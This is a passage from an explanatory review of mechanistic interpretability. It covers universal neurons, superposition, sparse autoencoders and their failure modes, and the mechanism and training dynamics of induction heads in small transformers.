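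There is less evidence on whether circuits recur, because researchers must work out the mechanism in each network before they can compare mechanisms. Chughtai and colleagues did this in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) for networks that learn group operations, which are rules for combining two elements into a third. Gurnee and colleagues quote their conclusion of "mixed evidence" and cite other work in which toy models solved the same task with different algorithms. The best-known candidate for a universal mechanism in language models is the induction head, which researchers have found in many models.

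### Counting universal neurons

For single neurons, Gurnee and colleagues supplied the numbers that the 2020 essay lacked. They took five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens of text through each copy and recorded when every neuron fired. For neuron i in one copy, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then subtracted the best correlation that they could get from random mixtures of neurons:

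excess(i) = average over the other copies of [best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures].

The subtraction corrects for the fact that, among thousands of candidates, some will correlate fairly well by luck. It also tests whether individual neurons are special, since a random mixture of neurons would correlate equally well if they were not.

They counted a neuron as universal if its excess was above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, a little over 1%. The figure was 4.16% for the small GPT-2 and 1.26% for Pythia-160M, a model from another family. Gurnee and colleagues admit that the threshold is arbitrary, so the exact percentages matter less than how small they are. They had also chosen favourable conditions, and models with different designs or training data would presumably have even less in common.

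The few neurons that matched were usually easy to interpret. Some fired on a particular letter, one fired when the previous token contained a comma, and another fired in medical text. The matching neurons tended to be inactive most of the time and to have large weights. Their closest matches were usually at a similar depth in the other copies, as with the high-low frequency detectors in image classifiers.

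*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in the deeper layers, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. The models use these neurons, since ablating them significantly worsened predictions. Ablating those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect.

The GPT-2 results rule out a strong version of universality in which most neurons have a counterpart in every similar model. They are weaker evidence against the claim that Olah and colleagues made, which covered directions as well as single neurons. If language models spread most of their features over many neurons, a search that matches neurons one by one will miss those features.

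Researchers have therefore begun to compare directions instead. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares the directions that sparse autoencoders learn in different models. *SharedSAE* (2026) explores the idea of a single dictionary of features for several language models. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features, a problem that neuron matching avoids. A mismatch between two models may then come from the autoencoders, so researchers need to know how much two runs on one model disagree before they can interpret the mismatch.

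## Mixed neurons and the attempt to separate their features

Searching for matching neurons makes sense only if neurons are reasonable units to match. Olah and colleagues had found two reasons in InceptionV1 to doubt that they are.

One mixed neuron, number 55 in layer mixed4e (written 4e:55), responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization turned up eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron has several unrelated triggers, rather than detecting something cats and cars have in common, such as the slight resemblance between eyes and headlights.

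The other was a circuit for cars. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars from windows in the upper part of its area and wheels in the lower part. In the next layer, the network spreads this signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs, rather than using it to build another dedicated car detector. Olah and colleagues called this superposition.

In the car circuit, the network forms a clean car detector and then mixes its signal with other features. This counts against the simple explanation that neurons are mixed because the network cannot yet distinguish the features. Olah and colleagues suggested that mixing saves neurons for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, a later layer can determine which of them a shared neuron is responding to. They gave no figures for how reliably later layers do this, so in 2020 this was only a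 plausible explanation of a single circuit.

### Twenty-five connections in one weight

In the curve circuit, each weight connects one known feature to another. If two connected neurons each had five unrelated meanings, any meaning of the earlier neuron could be relevant to any meaning of the later one. The network would have only one weight, or one grid of weights, for all 5 × 5 = 25 possible connections.

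Suppose 4e:55 has a positive weight to a neuron that responds to both trucks and kittens. The weight might be useful because a car's front is evidence for a truck, or because a cat's face is evidence for a kitten. But the weight also makes a car's front count as evidence for a kitten, and other neurons may have negative weights that cancel this out. A person can't interpret the weight without knowing which other neurons fire at the same time and what each means. A third layer of such neurons would give 125 paths to interpret. Ablation has the same problem, because removing 4e:55 removes evidence about both cats and cars.

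### Three features in two dimensions

Two neurons can represent three features, even though they supply only two numbers. For example, the features A, B and C can be three arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. The layer's activations are the sum of the arrows for the active features. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's arrow. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is cos 120° = −0.5. A ReLU, the same cut-off that ordinary neurons apply, then turns negative readings into zero.

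| Active features | Readings of A, B, C before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference completely. When two are active, both come out at half strength. When all three are active, their arrows cancel, and the activations are the same as when none are active.

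Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose that each is active with probability p, independently of the others, and that an error costs the square of its size. Two half-strength readings cost 0.25 each and three missed features cost 1 each, so the average cost is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

The network could instead give A and B a dimension each and ignore C, which gives an average loss of p. At p = 0.5, the average loss is 0.56 with the triangle and 0.5 when ignoring C, so the network does better without C. At p = 0.05, the loss is about 0.004 with the triangle and 0.05 when ignoring C. Superposition is therefore the better option when features are rare.

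Larger layers have far more room for it. An n-dimensional space has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

### When training produces superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether networks learn arrangements like this by themselves. They generated artificial inputs with n features, each of which was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze the features x into m dimensions and then recover them:

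h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction for feature i, and b is a list of constants. Training minimized Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The researchers could check which features the network stored because they had made the features, whereas nobody has a list of features to check against for a real network.

With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version without the ReLU always kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when the features were always active. As the features became active less often, it began to store extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. In larger runs, features also formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. A small change in importance or sparsity could abruptly take a feature from having no direction to sharing a dimension, or from sharing one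 to having its own.

Features that never occurred together were especially likely to interfere with each other, which fits the explanation for neurons that respond to both cars and dogs. This pattern also means that separately trained networks may mix the same features, so a mixed neuron could have a counterpart in another network and be mistaken for a universal one.

In versions with a layer of real neurons, some neurons represented one feature and others several, within the same model. The single-feature neurons tended to represent the most important features, which could explain why interpreting single neurons worked for curves and failed elsewhere. Many mixed neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others, so their strongest activations would mostly reflect the main feature and their weaker ones a mix. This may partly explain why Cammarata's labels fit the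 weak activations of neuron 379 less well than the strong ones, although the group attributed the difference to labelling errors.

Elhage and colleagues were very unsure how much of this carries over to real networks, especially the geometric shapes. Their experiments show that training can produce superposition and which conditions favour it, but they don't establish that superposition is why 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars.

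### Mixed neurons without superposition

Elhage and colleagues thought researchers could deal with the problem by training models without superposition, by finding the hidden directions in an ordinary model after training, or by combining the two. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt at the first approach, which the team abandoned. They even trained models in which only one neuron in a layer could fire at a time. This made superposition impossible, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

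They explain this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together, and each one determines the next token. The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token.

- If the neuron fires only for A, the model always gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens. The average penalty is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8.
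- If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. The average penalty is ln 2, or about 0.7.

The mixed neuron gives better predictions, so training favours it. Barez and colleagues cite further work in which mixed neurons arose even with enough neurons for every feature. Mixed neurons are therefore weak evidence for superposition. The car circuit is better evidence because it shows one feature spread over many neurons, although the essay describes only one such circuit. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

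Other researchers have since returned to changing the model itself, for example by forcing most of its weights to zero. But the method that spread most widely after 2023 is to look for features in an already trained model without changing it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. It has a large set of directions, its dictionary, and rewrites each list of activations h as a sum of a few of them:

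fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ),

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. The weights eᵢ and the constant cᵢ detect the feature, b is a baseline, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training minimizes the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, which keeps the features faithful to the activations. A dictionary with more directions than neurons can produce the same h in endless ways, so the second term penalizes the total activation to favour descriptions with few active features. The number λ balances the two terms. Penalizing the *number* of active features would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so it wouldn't show which way to adjust the weights during training. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making every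 fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate a feature's strength, even when it has found the right direction. If a single feature of true strength a is present and the autoencoder estimates its strength as f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. A Top-k autoencoder, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

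### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues began with a transformer that has one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the MLP layer's activations, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and closely studied one with 4,096. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues developed the approach independently in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

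Bricken and colleagues found it difficult to judge how well an autoencoder had worked. They wanted features that met three conditions: a person should be able to describe when the feature is active, changing it should affect later computation in a way that fits the description, and the features together should account for a significant part of what the layer does. They looked for a single number that would measure success and found none that satisfied them. One useful check was a feature's effect on the model's predictions. Because the autoencoder learns only from activations, this effect is separate evidence that the model uses the feature's direction.

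Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The researchers trained dictionaries of 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. They explained a few features by hand, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain sciences, then used automated methods to test whether most of the others were interpretable. They also amplified chosen features and put the altered activations back into the model, which changed its output.

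The interventions are the best evidence here because they show that some of the directions affect behaviour. The hand-picked features show that clear features exist in a large model, but they are little evidence of what a typical feature is like. Automated methods can cover many more features, commonly by inferring a description of each one from the inputs that activate it most strongly. This risks the same mistake as calling neuron 379 a clock detector after seeing only the photographs that activate it most.

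### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1, the network studied in the circuits thread, which provides a rare direct test of the 2020 account. The study covers the first five layers and uses dictionaries with two to eight times as many features as there are neurons. To avoid relying on the strongest activations, Gorton looked at photographs from ten levels of each feature's activation range.

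In mixed3b, some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others filled several gaps in that family. Gorton tested both kinds with drawn curves, as the original group had done.

The autoencoder also helped explain the neurons that respond to curves in two very different orientations. It split one of them mainly into three features, two that each responded to one orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the double feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher λ. The double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the single-curve features rose, which is expected if the neuron combines two curve detectors. But changing λ affects every feature, so this is suggestive evidence at best.

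The autoencoder split other neurons in a similar way. It divided neuron 44 in layer conv2d1, which the original catalogue had left uncategorized, into features for colour contrast, complex striped patterns and gradual changes of brightness at various angles. It also split a boundary neuron that preferred fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a separate one for fur.

These results support the description of the curve neurons but show that the family was incomplete. Some neurons that the group could not interpret were parts of interpretable features. But Gorton calls the study a very early report and gives examples without a systematic count. The study relies on the features' activations and visualizations, and doesn't trace the weights of the new curve features or ablate them. It also ends at mixed3b, so it doesn't test 4e:55 and the car circuit, which prompted the effort.

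If curves form one continuous loop, as Fel and colleagues argue, the number of new detectors may simply reflect the size of the dictionary.

### Faults of the method

This dependence on the analyst's choices extends beyond curves. In **feature splitting**, a feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for the word "bank" that splits into investment banks and river banks. That split is helpful, but other splits produce features that only detect particular words and have no broader meaning. Since larger dictionaries keep producing finer features, the number of features a model appears to have depends partly on the dictionary's size.

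**Feature absorption** is more troublesome, because it makes a feature with a sensible label unreliable. A dictionary might have one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short", but the penalty is higher for two active features than for one. The autoencoder can reduce the penalty by building part of the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature. The general feature then fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A researcher who looked only at the words that activate it would never notice the exception. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the feature with a probe for the same property, which will respond to the missing words.

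In a poorly tuned autoencoder, between 10% and 50% of features may be dead, meaning they never or almost never activate. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset such features to match inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. The problem persisted at scale, and in Claude 3 Sonnet the share of dead features rose with the size of the dictionary. Dead features waste computing power but don't mislead anyone, so they are a smaller worry than absorption.

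Different training runs also produce different dictionaries. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when only the random starting point changes. Common features with clear meanings tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot. A mismatch of that size between the dictionaries of two models is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

Part of the reason is that when directions are not at right angles, different sets of features can add up to the same activations. In the triangle example, A and B together give an arrow of length 1 that points midway between them. A single feature with that direction would produce the same activations with a lower penalty. If the dictionary contains that feature, the autoencoder may use it even when the model uses A and B.

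Every autoencoder leaves an error, h − ĥ, which contains whatever its features miss. Researchers can measure how much this error matters by running the model on the reconstruction ĥ. Barez and colleagues describe a version of this test with cross-layer transcoders, a related tool that researchers use to draw attribution graphs. When the transcoders' reconstructions replaced the output of every MLP layer in an 18-layer model, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. This test is harsher than replacing a single layer because errors build up across layers. Newer autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features, but these gains don't reliably make them more useful for other tasks.

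By 2026 researchers had done more to adjust their expectations of autoencoders than to fix the faults. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present an autoencoder's dictionary of features as one valid approximation of the activations and to report how stable it is across training runs. They consider autoencoders best suited to exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for. They think probes and other supervised methods may be more reliable for studying a concept chosen in advance. Some recent work fine-tunes the language model together with its autoencoder and keeps the feature directions nearly perpendicular to one another. This makes the features easier to recover, but it also changes the model that the researchers set out to understand.

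### The first claim without neurons

The first claim of *Zoom In* was about directions, so giving up neurons as the unit of analysis doesn't in itself refute it. The evidence for meaningful directions is much stronger than it was in 2020. Researchers have found them in an image classifier and a commercial language model, and have changed the language model's behaviour by altering some of them.

The idea that every feature is a single direction has held up less well. Barez and colleagues call it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and cite a number of counterexamples. They define a feature more broadly, as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on related behaviour. Both a direction and a loop of curve orientations fit this definition.

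The most doubtful claim is that features are the basic units of a network. A basic unit should not depend on the size of a dictionary or the random seed of a training run. Elhage and colleagues preferred to think of features as properties that would each get their own neuron in a sufficiently large network, but this is hard to test on the network being studied. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are made of features or features are a convenient description, though they thought the recurrence of features across models favoured the first view. The second view is easier to defend for most individual features, because dictionaries vary so much between runs on the same model. The first is more plausible for common features that recur across runs.

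Studying dictionary features instead of neurons also makes claims about circuits harder to check. Neuron 379 in InceptionV1 has the same weights for everyone, so critics can check a claim about it directly. A circuit between dictionary features depends on a second trained network, so a failed prediction may be due to an error in the proposed circuit or in that network.

Studying attention layers partly avoided the problem of mixed neurons. In a transformer without MLP layers, researchers can describe much of the computation without first splitting hidden activations into features. The Anthropic group took this approach in 2021, almost two years before *Towards Monosemanticity*.

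## How an induction head works in a two-layer transformer

An attention head consists of four weight matrices and has no neurons for a researcher to label. Elhage and colleagues found the matrices much easier to understand after multiplying them together in pairs. One product determines where the head attends, and the other determines what it copies from there.

### The QK and OV parts of a head

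Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i, and call the head's four matrices Q, K, V and O. The head computes a *query* Qxᵢ for the current position and a *key* Kxⱼ for each position j up to and including i. The dot product of the two is the score that position i gives to position j:

sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ.

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

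aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

The head also computes a *value* Vxⱼ at each position. It averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by O and adds the result to the stream:

output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(OV)xⱼ.

Q and K therefore matter only through the product QᵀK, and O and V only through OV. Elhage and colleagues call these products the QK and OV circuits. In a typical model from their paper, the stream has 768 dimensions and each layer has 12 heads with 64-dimensional queries, keys and values. Both products are 768 by 768 matrices, but each can use at most 64 independent directions of the stream.

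For heads in the first layer, the researchers could go further and express both products in terms of tokens. Let E be the matrix that turns a token into its starting vector, and U the matrix that turns the final stream into logits, the model's scores for each possible next token. The products become

EᵀQᵀKE and UOVE.

The QK and OV circuits can each be written as a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the QK table is the attention score from one token to another, ignoring position. An entry in the OV table is the amount by which attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. Because the rows and columns are tokens, researchers don't have to label them first, as they had to with the neurons in InceptionV1. But the tables are hard to study because a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives each one 2.5 billion entries.

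### What a single attention layer can do

In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, the logits at position i are

UEtᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aʰᵢⱼ(UOʰVʰE)tⱼ,

where tⱼ stands for the token at position j and h runs over the heads. The term UEtᵢ predicts the next token from the current one. Each head adds a prediction that depends on three tokens: an earlier one that it reads, the current one, and a possible next one. Elhage and colleagues call these triples skip-trigrams. For example, a head might read an earlier "keep" when the current token is "in" and raise the logit of "mind".

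This arrangement leads to predictable mistakes. The QK part links the earlier token to the current one, and the OV part links the earlier token to the next one, but nothing in the head links all three. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often found such errors in the tables, though they did not measure how much they worsened the model's predictions.

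Most heads in the one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying. If "Ralph" has already appeared, a head may raise the probability of "Ralph" wherever that word would be plausible. Some heads come close to induction when the tokenizer stores "Ralph" as a single token after a space but splits it into "R" and "alph" elsewhere. These heads attend from "R" back to the whole word and predict "alph". The model must have learned this connection in training, whereas an induction head can complete a pair of tokens that never appeared together in the training data.

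A single layer cannot do this because the score for a position depends only on the current token, the token at that position, and where the two are. Compare these two sequences:

- A B C D A
- C B A D A

After the last A, induction predicts B in the upper sequence and D in the lower one, since those are the tokens that followed A before. But in both sequences, B is at position 2, D is at position 4 and the current A is at position 5. A first-layer head gives B the same score in both sequences, and likewise for D, so it cannot favour B in one and D in the other. Adding heads to the same layer does not help, because they all read the stream before any of them has written to it.

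### Three kinds of composition

A head in the second layer reads a stream that already contains the output of the first-layer heads. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which it can use that output:

- **Q-composition:** the earlier head's output enters the query, so it affects what the later head looks for from the current position.
- **K-composition:** the output enters the keys, so it affects which positions match the query.
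- **V-composition:** the output enters the values, so it affects what the later head copies.

V-composition creates a "virtual attention head". If two heads in successive layers each copy from the previous token, together they can move information from two tokens back, with the combined matrix O₂V₂O₁V₁. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, so they do not reduce to a combined copying step. An induction head in these models depends on K-composition with a previous-token head.

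### The sequence A B C A

In a small example, the tokens A, B and C are the one-hot vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the residual stream at each position has two slots of three numbers each. One slot holds the token at that position, and the other starts at zero and will hold the token before it.

1. The previous-token head attends from each position to the one before and copies that token into the empty slot. At position 2, the stream changes from (0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0), which represents "B, preceded by A".
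2. At position 4, the induction head builds its query from the current token, A. It builds its keys from the slots that hold the previous tokens. Suppose that its QK part gives a score of 5 when the two match and 0 otherwise.
3. Softmax gives position 2 a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or about 0.98.
4. The OV part reads the token at each position, multiplied by these weights, and raises the logits of the same tokens.

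| Position | Token | Stored previous token | Score from position 4 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

If the OV part multiplies what it reads by 4, it adds about 3.92 to B's logit, 0.05 to A's and 0.03 to C's. If the logits were equal beforehand, the model would then give B a probability of about 96%. None of these steps depends on which tokens A and B are, so the same weights work for any repeated pair.

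The example also shows how an attention map can mislead. A map of the induction head would show the last A attending to B, but not that the A before B is the reason. Elhage and colleagues suspected that gradient-based methods, which include many saliency maps, would miss this too. The derivative of the attention on B with respect to B's score is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, compared with a maximum of 0.25. When nearly all of a head's attention is on one position, a small change in that position's key has almost no effect, so these methods attribute little to the earlier A.

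### Finding the circuit in a trained model

To find out which heads work together in a trained two-layer model, the researchers measured how much each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. For K-composition, the measure is

‖Q₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁‖ / (‖Q₂ᵀK₂‖ ‖O₁V₁‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. It is zero if the later head's keys ignore every direction that the earlier head writes to. The researchers subtracted the value they would expect from random matrices of the same shapes. What remained was remarkably simple: several second-layer heads had K-composition with a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token.

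Part of this simplicity came from a bug. Olah later reported that the group's software had multiplied the matrices in the wrong order, which highlighted induction and hid other kinds of composition. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The published mechanism therefore still held after the correction, but it was incomplete even for the model chosen to illustrate it.

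The researchers tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help predict such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the token that came after the earlier copy of the current token. When there was no earlier copy, they attended to a special token at the start of the text and had essentially no effect.

To check that they could ignore virtual attention heads, the researchers ran the model several times with its attention patterns frozen. In the first of these runs, they kept every head's output out of the residual stream. In each later run, they added the outputs saved from the run before, which allowed paths through one more head. The change in prediction error from one run to the next shows how much paths of each length contribute. Paths through two heads contributed little, so V-composition was not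 important in this model. Induction heads could still be important, because freezing the attention patterns preserves the effects of Q- and K-composition.

### The eigenvalue test

The mechanism requires the induction head's OV part to copy tokens and its QK part to match them. Nobody can check this by reading billions of entries, so the researchers used eigenvalues as a summary. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if

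Mv = λv.

For M = UOVE, a positive eigenvalue λ means that a combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. An example is all the capitalized forms of one word, or plural words with positive weights and singular words with negative ones. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so a large majority of positive eigenvalues suggests copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, which agreed with the researchers' reading of the tables.

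The researchers applied the same test to the matrix that compares the current token with the one stored by the previous-token head. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. The researchers had picked out these heads for their high K-composition, but that did not guarantee positive eigenvalues for matching, because the measure of composition ignores sign. A head with high K-composition could use what it reads from the previous-token head to avoid matches, which would make the eigenvalues negative.

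Positive eigenvalues do not guarantee that every token promotes itself, however. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

| | Reading token 1 | Reading token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of token 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Change in logit of token 2 | 2 | 4 |

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, but reading token 1 *lowers* the logit of token 1. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3, so this matrix copies only on average. It is also unclear exactly what counts as copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than individual tokens, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. The group also tried other measures, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. The eigenvalue test is good evidence for the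 induction heads, but mostly because it agrees with these measures and the results on random sequences.

### A different mechanism in GPT-2

Elhage and colleagues reported a second way to build an induction head in GPT-2. That model adds a position embedding, a vector that encodes the position's number, to the stream at the start. Its heads can therefore copy positions as well as tokens. For A B C A, the steps are:

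1. At position 4, an earlier head finds the previous A by matching tokens and copies its *position*, 1, into the stream.
2. A later head builds its query from the copied position, moved forward by one, and attends to position 2.
3. Its OV part copies B.

This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the query. Moving the position forward is easy if the embedding contains sine and cosine waves. Suppose position n is encoded as (cos αn, sin αn) for some fixed angle α. Rotating this pair by α gives (cos α(n + 1), sin α(n + 1)), the code for the next position. A rotation is a matrix multiplication, so Q and K can carry it out. The researchers call this "pointer arithmetic", after the way a program calculates an address in memory.

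Their own two-layer models could not use this method, because position information enters only when a head computes its queries and keys. The values do not contain it, so no head can copy it. Rotary position encoding, a popular alternative, has the same effect. A set of exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread website asks readers to write weights for both mechanisms by hand. As with the handwritten curve detectors, working weights would not show which algorithm a trained model uses.

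The GPT-2 variant is also relevant to universality because two models can use different circuits to continue A B … A with B. Finding induction heads in many models is therefore better evidence that the behaviour recurs than that the same circuit recurs.

### How complete the account is

Olsson and colleagues later described the 2021 work as a "near-complete account" of how the one- and two-layer models function. The original paper qualified what "complete" might mean by comparing understanding a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, where the algorithm is fully understood but there is far too much content for a person to hold in mind.

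In one respect, this account is more exact than that of the curve circuit. InceptionV1 sets every neuron's negative values to zero, and the published grids leave out one such step. In an attention-only transformer, the logits are a linear function of the tokens once the attention patterns are fixed, so the researchers could expand the simplified equations into a sum of separate paths without approximation. The actual models also rescale the residual stream before each layer by an amount that varies with the input, which the equations treat as a changing weight on the paths.

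Although the equations are exact, the short description of an induction head only summarizes the matrices. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how much this summary leaves out. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports their experiments on another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer. Causal scrubbing replaces the activations that should not matter under a hypothesis with activations from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict about as well as before.

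The experiments used text from the web, at tokens where induction was likely to help. Feeding the induction heads an unrelated text raised the prediction error from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then measured how much of this difference they could recover by restoring only the inputs that the simple mechanism needs:

| Restriction on the induction heads | Difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Values come only from the token embeddings | 90% |
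| Keys come only from the previous-token head, reading the previous token | 79% |
| Queries come only from the token embeddings | 51% |
| All three at once | 35% |

35% is a poor result for a mechanism that people often present as fully understood. The later experiments show that the missing pieces are mostly elaborations of this mechanism. Some first-layer heads attend to the current token and to earlier copies of it, and pass on its identity in a changed form that the induction heads also use. The induction heads also match on more than one token, so they respond more strongly when both tokens before B recur. A hypothesis that allowed for these effects recovered 86%. A looser one that left several first-layer heads untouched recovered 91%, but it explains less because it specifies less about what those heads do.

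Elhage and colleagues had called K-composition with a previous-token head the "minimal" way to make an induction head, and had seen other two-layer models match further back. The scrubbing results therefore contradict the simplified version that spread from their paper more than the paper itself. The results also show that a circuit can be correct as an algorithm and still account for only about a third of a component's measured effect.

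Leaving out MLP layers limits the account much more severely. MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and many attention heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues expected their method to explain less than the remaining third. Olsson and colleagues found weight and eigenvalue analysis much harder in large models with MLPs. They also admitted that the 2021 definition of an induction head was vague and covered several behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. In 2022 they instead defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, so a head can qualify without anyone having traced its circuit.

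*Universal Response* (2024) says that researchers had successfully reverse-engineered the two-layer mechanism but had not managed to scale such decompositions to larger models. The paper makes small changes to single tokens in the residual stream and checks the model's response for signs of induction.

A head may also not always be the right unit. Treating each head as a single component worked well in the two-layer models. But *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes preliminary work at Anthropic on whether attention features might be in superposition, with one feature spread over several heads. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), explains attention patterns through interactions between learned features instead of the pairs of tokens used in the 2021 method. This approach can be used after many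 layers have transformed the residual stream, but the rows and columns no longer have meanings that are known in advance.

### How training can produce the circuit

Elhage and colleagues examined their models after training, so they did not explain how training produces two heads that are useful only together. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, using models small enough for mathematical proofs. They first trained an ordinary two-layer transformer, with one head per layer and no MLPs, on lists of items and their labels. After each list, one item appears again and the model must produce its label, following the pattern A B … A → B.

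Because the model had only 32 tokens and 32 positions, the researchers could display all its weights. In the first layer, the largest weights made each position attend to the one before it. In the second, they matched the current token with the token that the first layer had retrieved. The final layer output the token that the second had read. Apart from some noise, these weights form the K-composition circuit, which the model learned during training.

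For the proofs, the researchers simplified the model further. They merged Q and K into one matrix, removed V and O, and placed each layer's output beside the existing stream instead of adding it to the stream. If each item is a list of D numbers, this network has 28D² weights. They assumed that all weights start at zero, that every training step averages over all possible data, and that rotating the items, labels or position vectors doesn't change the distribution of the data.

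The last assumption does most of the work. If a rotation does not change the data, it cannot change the average update to the weights either. Each block of a weight matrix can then only be a multiple of the identity matrix, a multiple of the fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's, or a sum of the two. As a result, 19 numbers describe the whole network throughout training, however large D is. When the researchers trained the network by the usual method, on random samples, the weights ended up with the predicted structure, and only three of the 19 numbers became large:

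- α₃ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β₂ makes the repeated item attend to the label whose stored item matches.
- γ₃ outputs that label.

Muşat and colleagues then trained the network with the other 16 numbers held at zero. The induction head formed in much the same way, and slightly sooner, so its formation does not depend on some temporary structure. For this reduced version, they proved that the three numbers always emerge in the same order and that the time until the induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. Doubling a long context should therefore roughly quadruple the training time needed to produce the head.

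These results explain how gradient descent can assemble the circuit when induction is the only way to succeed. Ordinary text also contains common word pairs and grammar, regularities that the assumption about rotations excludes. The time estimate may therefore not apply to language models, where learning these regularities competes with induction as a way to reduce the prediction error.

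## The 2022 case that induction heads drive in-context learning

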